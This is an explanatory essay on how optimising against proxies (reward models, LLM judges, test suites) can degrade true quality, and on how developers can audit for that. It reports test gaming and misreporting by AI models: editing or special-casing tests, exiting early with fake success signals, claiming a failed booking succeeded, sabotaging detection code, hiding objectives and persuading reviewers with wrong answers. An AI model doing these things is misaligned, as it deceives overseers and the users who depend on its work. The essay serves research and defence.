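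The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing abnormal heartbeats reduced deaths, in patients whose abnormal beats the drugs could suppress. It randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 on the placebo (3.5 per cent) had died (Journal Watch, 1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the risk of death on the drugs as 2.5 times that on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

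*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox* as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The same can happen when a developer trains a model. In an invented example, a tax company trains a model on a reward model's scores and divides the answers into high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

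| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a high score | 50% | 80% |
| Correct among high-scoring answers | 80% | 60% |
| Correct among low-scoring answers | 40% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 52% |

Both before and after training, a high-scoring answer is 40 percentage points more likely to be correct than a low-scoring one. The correlation between score and correctness falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. A company that checked only these two measures would conclude that the reward model was still working, even though its customers now get more wrong answers.

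In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for surrogates. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his four criteria: the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, the outcome depends on the surrogate, and the surrogate fully accounts for the treatment's effect on the outcome. Under the last criterion, two patients with the same surrogate value should have the same expected outcome whether or not they received the treatment. The tax company's reward model fails this criterion, because a high-scoring answer had an 80 per cent chance of being correct before training and only 60 per cent afterwards.

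Few surrogates could meet these criteria, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment can also fail them for another, just as a reward model that is adequate for choosing between four drafts might be inadequate for a long training run.

Researchers have since moved towards measuring how well a surrogate predicts a treatment's effect. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse: whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second question requires data from several randomised trials.

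A proxy can predict how individual patients will fare but still be a poor guide to a treatment's effect. In some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery, the surgeon later finds no remaining tumour. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the rate of relapse and similar events was 56 per cent lower in these patients than in the others. But a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining tumour explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on event-free survival. For another surrogate, survival without recurrence after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, the corresponding figure was 85 per cent.

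Buyse and colleagues give several reasons for such a mismatch. Patients with less dangerous tumours may both respond better to drugs and live longer, so the two correlate even if the response has no effect on survival. A treatment can also affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect. And doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which narrows the difference in survival.

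The first two reasons carry over to language models. Easy questions tend to get both high scores and correct answers, whether or not raising the score makes answers more accurate. Training may also change something the reward model doesn't score, for instance by making the model less willing to admit doubt. The developer therefore has to check whether optimisation moves the proxy and the target together.

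A developer could treat each training run as a trial and compare the rise in score with the rise in gold labels across runs. With enough runs, it could also estimate the surrogate threshold effect described by Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real improvement in the outcome. Such estimates can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, a drug's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival in 10 early trials, but 46 per cent in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients had by then gained better treatments after progression. A new training method could likewise make a reward model's track record obsolete.

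### Auditing the optimised policy

Suppose the tax company wants to know whether the latest 500 steps of training have helped. It draws 200 recent customer questions at random and has both the starting policy and the current policy answer each one. The accountants mark all 400 answers without knowing which policy wrote them, which takes 200 hours at half an hour per answer.

The company needs answers from the current policy because training may have produced mistakes that didn't exist when it last collected labels. Asking both policies the same questions keeps an easier set of questions from looking like progress, and makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 200 shared questions, only the current policy is right on 30 and only the old one is right on 18. The improvement is then 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If each policy had a separate set of 200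 questions, the standard error would be nearly 5 points. Even the paired result could easily be due to chance, so the company would need several times as many questions to detect a change of that size reliably.

The sample has to be random because other ways of choosing answers hide particular errors. Complaints miss the wrong answers that please customers, and a review of low-scoring answers misses the ones the reward model wrongly scores highly. The company may label more high-scoring answers, because training concentrates the model's output there, provided it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

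The company can use the audit to check whether the average gold label rose along with the average score, and whether answers with the same score are as good as they were before training. The second check can give an early warning, because quality at a given score may start to fall while the average gold label is still rising.

A single audit soon goes out of date. The decline in Ye and Benton's experiments began at different points in different runs, so a developer can't work out a safe stopping point once and reuse it. But frequent audits make false alarms more likely. If the developer tests for a decline at the 5 per cent level ten times during a run that has none, using new questions each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. The developer could check each alarm on a second sample before abandoning the run.

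### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge can mark a million answers, far more than the few hundred that accountants can mark. If the company knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's figures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose TPR is 0.9, TNR is 0.8 and 600 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 540 of the good answers and 80 of the 400 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 62 per cent.

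*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation and solves it for the true rate:

observed = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the figures above, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.60. This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from 1978 work on medical screening.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores from an imperfect judge overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong one's. For the tax company's judge, scores change from too high to too low at an accuracy of 67 per cent. Differences between models also shrink, so a true improvement of 10 points appears as 7.

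The correction is accurate only if its error rates are accurate. Suppose training teaches the policy to make mistakes that the judge doesn't detect, so that TNR falls to 0.5 while TPR stays at 0.9, and the judge now passes 75 per cent of answers.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 75% | +13 points |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 79% | +19 points |
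| True rate | 60% | 62.5% | +2.5 points |

The old correction makes the estimate worse than no correction. It divides the measured improvement by 0.7 to undo the judge's tendency to shrink differences, but that improvement comes mostly from the judge's new errors, so the division enlarges them.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the proportion of good to bad answers changes, as long as the judge's decision depends only on whether an answer is good. Optimisation breaks that condition because it favours the bad answers that the judge passes.

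Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's error rates vary between the models it evaluates. The measure was Youden's J (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In the biology case, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model lower with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave estimates further from the truth than the raw scores.

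These were two separate models, and neither had trained against the judge. A policy trained against it could well show a larger shift. Fiedler advises developers to measure J for each model, with a confidence interval, before they trust a corrected comparison. He adds that finding no significant difference in J is necessary but doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe.

The company could get these measurements from its audit. If 75 of the current policy's 200 answers are bad, the standard error of TNR is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

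It should watch TNR more closely than the judge's overall agreement with the accountants. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about judges of AI agents, because wrongly failing an agent leads to a retry, while wrongly passing one can put a broken agent into use. When the researchers rewrote a judge's rubric using examples with known outcomes, the rate of false passes fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent, although agreement did not improve significantly. The fall comes from just three cases, so it is more useful as an illustration of how the two measures differ than as evidence for the method.

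### Combining many judge scores with a few gold labels

Once the company has 200 new labels, it can estimate the current policy's accuracy without the judge by averaging the accountants' marks. Before training, when 60 per cent of answers were good, that average had a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the same 200 labels to estimate TPR and TNR and correct the judge's pass rate also gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, even if the judge marks unlimited answers. The correction saves labelling mainly when the company reuses old error rates, which is unsafe after training. If TPR and TNR were both 0.95, the correction would be worthwhile even with new labels, because its standard error would fall to 1.7 points.

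*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the labels. In the version known as PPI++, as Fiedler presents it, the estimate is

gold average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Suppose the accountants approve 60 per cent of the current policy's 200 labelled answers, and the judge passes 74 per cent of those answers but 75 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was apparently a little worse than usual, so the true rate is probably slightly above 60 per cent. The weight λ sets how much of the judge's one-point difference to add to the estimate, from none at λ = 0, where the judge has no effect, to the full point at λ = 1. A formula gives the λ that minimises the expected error, which is about 0.5 here, so the estimate is 60.5 per cent.

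The judge's leniency mostly cancels because it affects both of the judge's averages. The judge's scores help show whether the labelled sample was typical. With the judge as it was before training, this halves the variance, so 200 labels give about the same precision as 400 would without the judge. Once TNR has dropped to 0.5, they give only the precision of about 250. A judge that training has made less accurate therefore saves less labelling, but it doesn't bias the result.

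This protection depends on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers the company wants to assess. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods can give biased results when the two sets differ. The company therefore can't reuse last month's labels and must pay for new ones at each audit. This makes the method less attractive to developers with few labels, but it also removes the temptation to assume that the judge's errors have stayed the same.

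### Forecasting the gain before optimising

An audit finds a problem only after training has caused it. In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a way to forecast how much a small amount of optimisation will improve quality as people rate it. The developer needs a few hundred existing outputs, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings. If d is the KL divergence that optimisation will use, the forecast is

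gain ≈ A√d + B·d

The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. It determines the initial gain from optimizing slightly towards higher scores. B describes how the gain departs from that initial trend as outputs with unusually high scores become more common. Two proxies with the same correlation to the same set of human ratings have the same A but can differ in B. If the correlation is 0.35 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, A is about 0.5. At d = 0.10, the forecast gain is then 0.16 if B is zero and 0.10 if B is −0.6.

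Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients on 30 per cent of a dataset and tested the forecasts on the rest. They simulated optimisation by giving more weight to high-scoring items, without training a model, and calculated how the average human rating changed. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, they used one person's ratings as the proxy and the other raters' as the target. The average gain at d = 0.10 was 0.215 rating points. The forecast missed by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for a forecast that used only A. When GPT-4o's scores served as the proxy, the gain was 0.068, and the two forecasts missed by 0.012 and 0.017 respectively.

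The second rating helps because B is sensitive to noise. On SummEval, adding another expert's rating cut the average error in B by about 30 per cent. For 300 items, that takes 300 extra judgements, which the developer can reuse for other proxies as long as the items and the human target stay the same. Simpler methods that fit a curve directly to the rated items did about as well as the formula.

The method's main limit is that Choi and colleagues checked its forecasts in detail only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 uses about 0.19. Of the 2,101 best-of-n results they examined, only four fell within that range. Earlier OpenAI experience put the peak of reinforcement learning at around 10 nats, far beyond what these coefficients can predict. A negative B means only that the gains are slowing, which is weaker evidence than a forecast of decline. When Choi and colleagues trained a small model,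 with a second reward model standing in for people, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance. A developer could use the method to reject a proxy that doesn't help even at the start, but would still need audits during training.

### Following the correlation during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried continuous monitoring on a deliberately bad proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not its answer was right. During training they also recorded the true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and calculated its correlation with the proxy over a moving window.

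The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the correlation between them ended at −0.02. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The model had learned to write until it reached the 256-token limit, and the instructions told it to put the answer last. It may therefore have run out of room before answering, or it may have learned not to commit to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell which, and they ran the experiment only once.

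The correlation stayed around zero for most of the run, so it did not show when things went wrong. It would have been more useful before training, as a reason to reject the proxy. Even with a better proxy, the correlation is hard to interpret. It can fall because the policy's outputs have become so similar that their scores hardly vary, and it can stay clearly positive while quality declines, as in the tax company's example. A developer should plot the average gold label beside it and calculate the correlation within each prompt.

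Sahoo and Shenk also designed a diagnostic score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but they built it from citations, jargon and length, the same features that the proxy rewarded. During training the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, and nearly every answer scored almost the same, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that such a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. The true reward met that condition, but only because the questions had known answers that a program could easily check. For open-ended advice, the tax company would have to estimate its true reward from occasional audits.

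### Auditing the tests that grade code

A test suite has a true positive rate and a true negative rate like any other evaluator, even though it gives the same result every time and isn't affected by writing style. It can fail good code that solves the problem in an unexpected way, and it can pass bad code if the tests never exercise the faults.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. A change can do what the tests require and still be badly written, poorly documented or likely to break something else. If the target is a maintainer's approval, the tests have a low true negative rate (TNR), meaning they fail too few of the changes a maintainer would reject, and a model's pass rate overstates how much usable work it does.

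OpenAI found the opposite error in 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample wasn't random, but it implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, have faulty tests. OpenAI also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark.

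Tests that reject correct solutions can distort comparisons between models when they hold some models back more than others. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution can pass a test that accepts only that solution, while a model that works out a different, equally good one fails. The test then has a different true positive rate for each model, so a correction based on one model's rate would be wrong for the other.

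Evaluators must use judgement to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In 2026, METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a given length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops those attempts. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than, longer than or equal to the length of these tasks, respectively.

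The best figure depends on the target. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted to do should count cheating as failure. That may understate what the model could do if it couldn't cheat, but excluding the attempts where it cheated doesn't fix the problem, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't solve. Reporting all three figures at least shows readers how much the result depends on how cheating is counted.

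### When wrong answers persuade people

Every method so far treats the gold labels as correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed how training can undermine that assumption. They trained language models with human feedback to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

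In the terms used above, the human evaluators' TNR had fallen. Suppose the tax company replaces its accountants with hurried reviewers whose TPR is 0.9 and whose TNR drops from 0.8 to 0.56 during training. If 60 per cent of answers are correct throughout, the reviewers' approval rate rises from 62 to about 72 per cent. An audit that treated their labels as ground truth would show a clear improvement, although accuracy had not changed. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce the error, because it estimates the approval rate these reviewers would give if they labelled every answer.

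Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because their tasks had known answers. The models were much weaker than those of 2026 and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. More capable models could write more persuasive errors, but careful evaluators with better tools could catch more of them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, studied people who checked factual claims with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. An accountant checking an answer should therefore probably see the relevant section of the statute before a judge model's opinion, especially if that model also supplied the training signal.

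The tax company can also measure its accountants' error rates by mixing answers that specialists have already checked, some of them wrong, into the accountants' work and counting how many wrong ones they approve. These answers should come from the optimised policy, since errors invented for the test may be much easier to spot. The specialists need more time than the accountants, or evidence that the policy couldn't influence, such as a ruling from the tax authority. Otherwise, persuasive wrong answers may mislead them too.

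## How can auditors find what a flawed proxy has taught a model?

The tax company can compare scores with gold labels to learn that its reward model now passes more wrong answers, but this doesn't show what those answers have in common. To find out, an auditor can look for the mistake in the evaluator, in the preference data used to train it, or in the behaviour of the model trained on its scores.

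### Editing an answer and scoring it again

An auditor can test any other feature of an answer the way the earlier experiment tested added citations, by changing that feature alone and checking whether the score changes. Rewording a tax answer without changing its meaning should barely affect the score, but changing only the filing deadline to a wrong date should lower it.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of answers from the first RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and renamed variables in code. Most of the edits change both answers in the same way, so the better answer should still score higher. The ten reward models they tested lost accuracy in every category of edit, and in many cases did worse than chance. In the mathematics questions, every correct answer had its final result in a box, while every wrong one gave it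 under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73, because part of the original score had come from recognising the format.

The most accurate of the seven reward models that output a numerical score also lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat questions, this reduced the average drop in accuracy from editing from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. The training used only paraphrases but also helped with other edits. On safety questions, however, the new reward model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, even on the edited versions.

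An attempt to remove one bias can create its opposite. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness and apparently overcorrected.

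Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models gave the confident one a higher score. Training on such scores would make the tax model less likely to express doubt, even if no one intended this.

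They could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. If p is the resulting direction and h the activations for a new answer, the correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This worked for length, hedging and the order of answers. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for a preference for a particular language model's style, presumably because no single direction captures either.

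Auditors often don't need to edit an agent's output to separate style from content, because an agent can describe a task as finished when it isn't. In one case from Quinn and colleagues, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked, and a generic judge passed the run with high confidence. Rewriting the judge's rubric reduced such false passes on customer-service runs but hardly helped on shopping tasks, where the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs instead of 23. With either rubric, the judge also recognised only 2 of the 10 successful customer-service runs. Quinn and colleagues used a small model with 7 billion parameters as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might do much better.

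### Searching for preferences nobody has named

These stress tests cover only the features an auditor thinks to change. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method for finding features in preference data without specifying them in advance.

1. They convert both answers in each pair to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, and subtract one from the other.
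2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few features from a limited set. They allow 32 features per dataset and about four per pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

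They applied this to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the associations they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena votes | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
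| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |

A developer who mixes the first two datasets may therefore reward refusals of harmful requests in some examples and penalise them in others. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples that penalised refusals, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37 per cent and overall performance did not fall.

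The features account for only about two-thirds of what a reward model trained on the same labels can predict beyond chance. The method also can't detect a preference about something that never varies. If both answers in every pair state the filing deadline, auditors can't tell from the data whether people care about deadlines. The associations don't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, either. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the choices, so accidental associations are still worth finding.

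A reward model may learn different habits from those in its data, so auditors need to examine the model separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that starts with 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model. It proposes an explanation for each pair, then uses altered answers to filter the explanations. The method produced six explanations for one reward model, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training on examples built from such findings improved all three reward models tested on two bias benchmarks.

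Auditors can reduce preference data to a short list of written principles, as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) proposed, but the list doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. If one principle favours short answers and another favours stating every exception, a judge must decide which matters more. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by asking a language model for an overall verdict and by counting which answer more of the principles favoured. The two methods gave the same verdict only 73 per cent of the time. An auditor who finds nothing objectionable in the principles therefore still doesn't know which answers they will reward.

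### The hidden-objective game

An auditor who knows an evaluator's biases still doesn't know which of them a model has learned, or whether it has learned something more general from them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could work this out by examining the model.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, so it had learned more than the specific habits it was trained on. Its behaviour was consistent with a broader objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly scored highly. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal that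 objective when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the training had worked. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, prompts designed to make it reveal more than it normally would, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

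The comparison suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind, because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. In addition, the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain English. When a real reward model overrates long answers, the auditor may have no such document, although searching the preference data might still turn up clues.

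### Comparing auditing methods

Human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare methods with them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, several of which resemble those a flawed reward can produce. These include flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, and writing code that handles only the test cases while presenting it as a full solution.

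For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and two from documents that described it. The team then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method. The more effective method also penalised the model's earlier confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

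| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't require access to the model's activations, which seems to conflict with the result of the four-team game, but all three let the investigator do things that an ordinary chat window doesn't. For example, the investigator can have the model continue raw text, without the markers that separate user from assistant. The model may then repeat material it has learned to withhold as the assistant. An outside auditor with only the public chat product is closer to the first row.

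Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text, the investigator never tried it. Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. On a model that wrote code only for the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems and their input formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty also often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

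Results also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and received the more effective training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward works through examples of behaviour, so the lower figure may be a better guide to real cases, though Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test models trained that way.

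### Tasks that only cheating can pass

An auditor who already suspects a particular habit can build a task that exposes it. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini did this for coding models that exploit tests. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 4 while the test demands 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and stop if the tests were flawed, so any model that passed had probably cheated.

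Zhong and colleagues altered the tests by either changing one expected result or adding a second test that contradicted an existing one. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of those with a changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on self-contained programming puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the tasks with a changed result. These rates describe an earlier generation of models, all from 2025.

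Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or code that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the function's answer accordingly. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory checks could both pass.

Cheating rates varied widely with the set-up. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the software projects, letting models flag a task for human attention and quit reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable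 tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped models from editing them, but did not stop other kinds of cheating.

A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. It doesn't show what caused the cheating. Training that rewards passing tests is an obvious possible cause, but Zhong and colleagues tested finished models and could not compare different training histories. Not every pass is deliberate, either. When the researchers hid the tests, a few passes remained, and most of these seemed to come from code written to handle unexpected inputs.

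These tasks are also useful for testing monitors, because the auditor knows that nearly every passing attempt broke the instructions. Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent of the cheating on the software projects. It missed some attempts that came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions.

### How cheating on tests can spread

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that a coding model that games a few tests may have a broader fault. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program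 with a success signal before the tests could fail.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, in ways the researchers had not trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

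Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Three other remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

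Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which exploits one proxy can learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator whether or not it does the task. That could explain why the model cheats on other tests, but it doesn't easily explain why permission to cheat matters, since the model learns the same strategy either way. Another possibility is that the model's original training text associates cheating with dishonest people, so learning to cheat makes other dishonest behaviour more likely. Permission would then matter because it weakens that association.

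Work on simpler examples gives this second explanation some support. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports that prompts suppress a trait only if they describe it. Such a prompt already produces some of the behaviour, so training has less to change, and the model may learn to show the trait only when similar instructions are present. The trait still sometimes appears without the prompt. A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), offers a way to choose the instruction. Before training, the developer looks for one that strongly elicits the bad behaviour but elicits little of the good behaviour that training is meant to teach. The more strongly the instruction elicits the bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour tends to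 remain afterwards.

If a small flaw in a test suite can have such effects, a developer can't judge the flaw's importance by how many tasks it affects. A verifier that accepts an early exit in 1 per cent of tasks wastes few rewards, but it could teach the model something that affects everything it does. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, chose tasks on which cheating would succeed, and used some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The result also may not extend to milder flaws. If the second explanation is right, a reward model that slightly overrates long answers should carry less risk, because few people regard a long answer as dishonest.

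### What a clean audit can rule out

A clean audit should be more reassuring the more often the method finds faults that exist. Suppose the tax company thinks, before the audit, that there is a 30 per cent chance its model has a harmful hidden behaviour. The table applies Bayes' rule to three detection rates from AuditBench, assuming the audit never reports a fault in a sound model.

| Method and type of model | Detection rate | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
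|---|---|---|
| Raw text with a helper; learned from documents, milder training against confession | 87% | 5% |
| Average of all tools; same type of model | 51% | 17% |
| Average of all tools; learned from demonstrations, stronger training against confession | 22% | 25% |

The company doesn't know which row applies to its own model, and Sheshadri and colleagues concede that nobody knows which of their models best resembles a future one. The assumption about false alarms is also generous. In AuditBench, the investigator makes ten guesses and a grader who knows the answer picks the right one, whereas a real auditor would have to investigate all ten.

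Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues (2025, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves clear traces in a model's activations, whereas a fault that develops over a long training run may leave more diffuse ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to resist questioning, which may make the planted behaviours harder to find. Most models with natural faults have had no such training; GPT-4o, for example, was not trained to hide its flattery.

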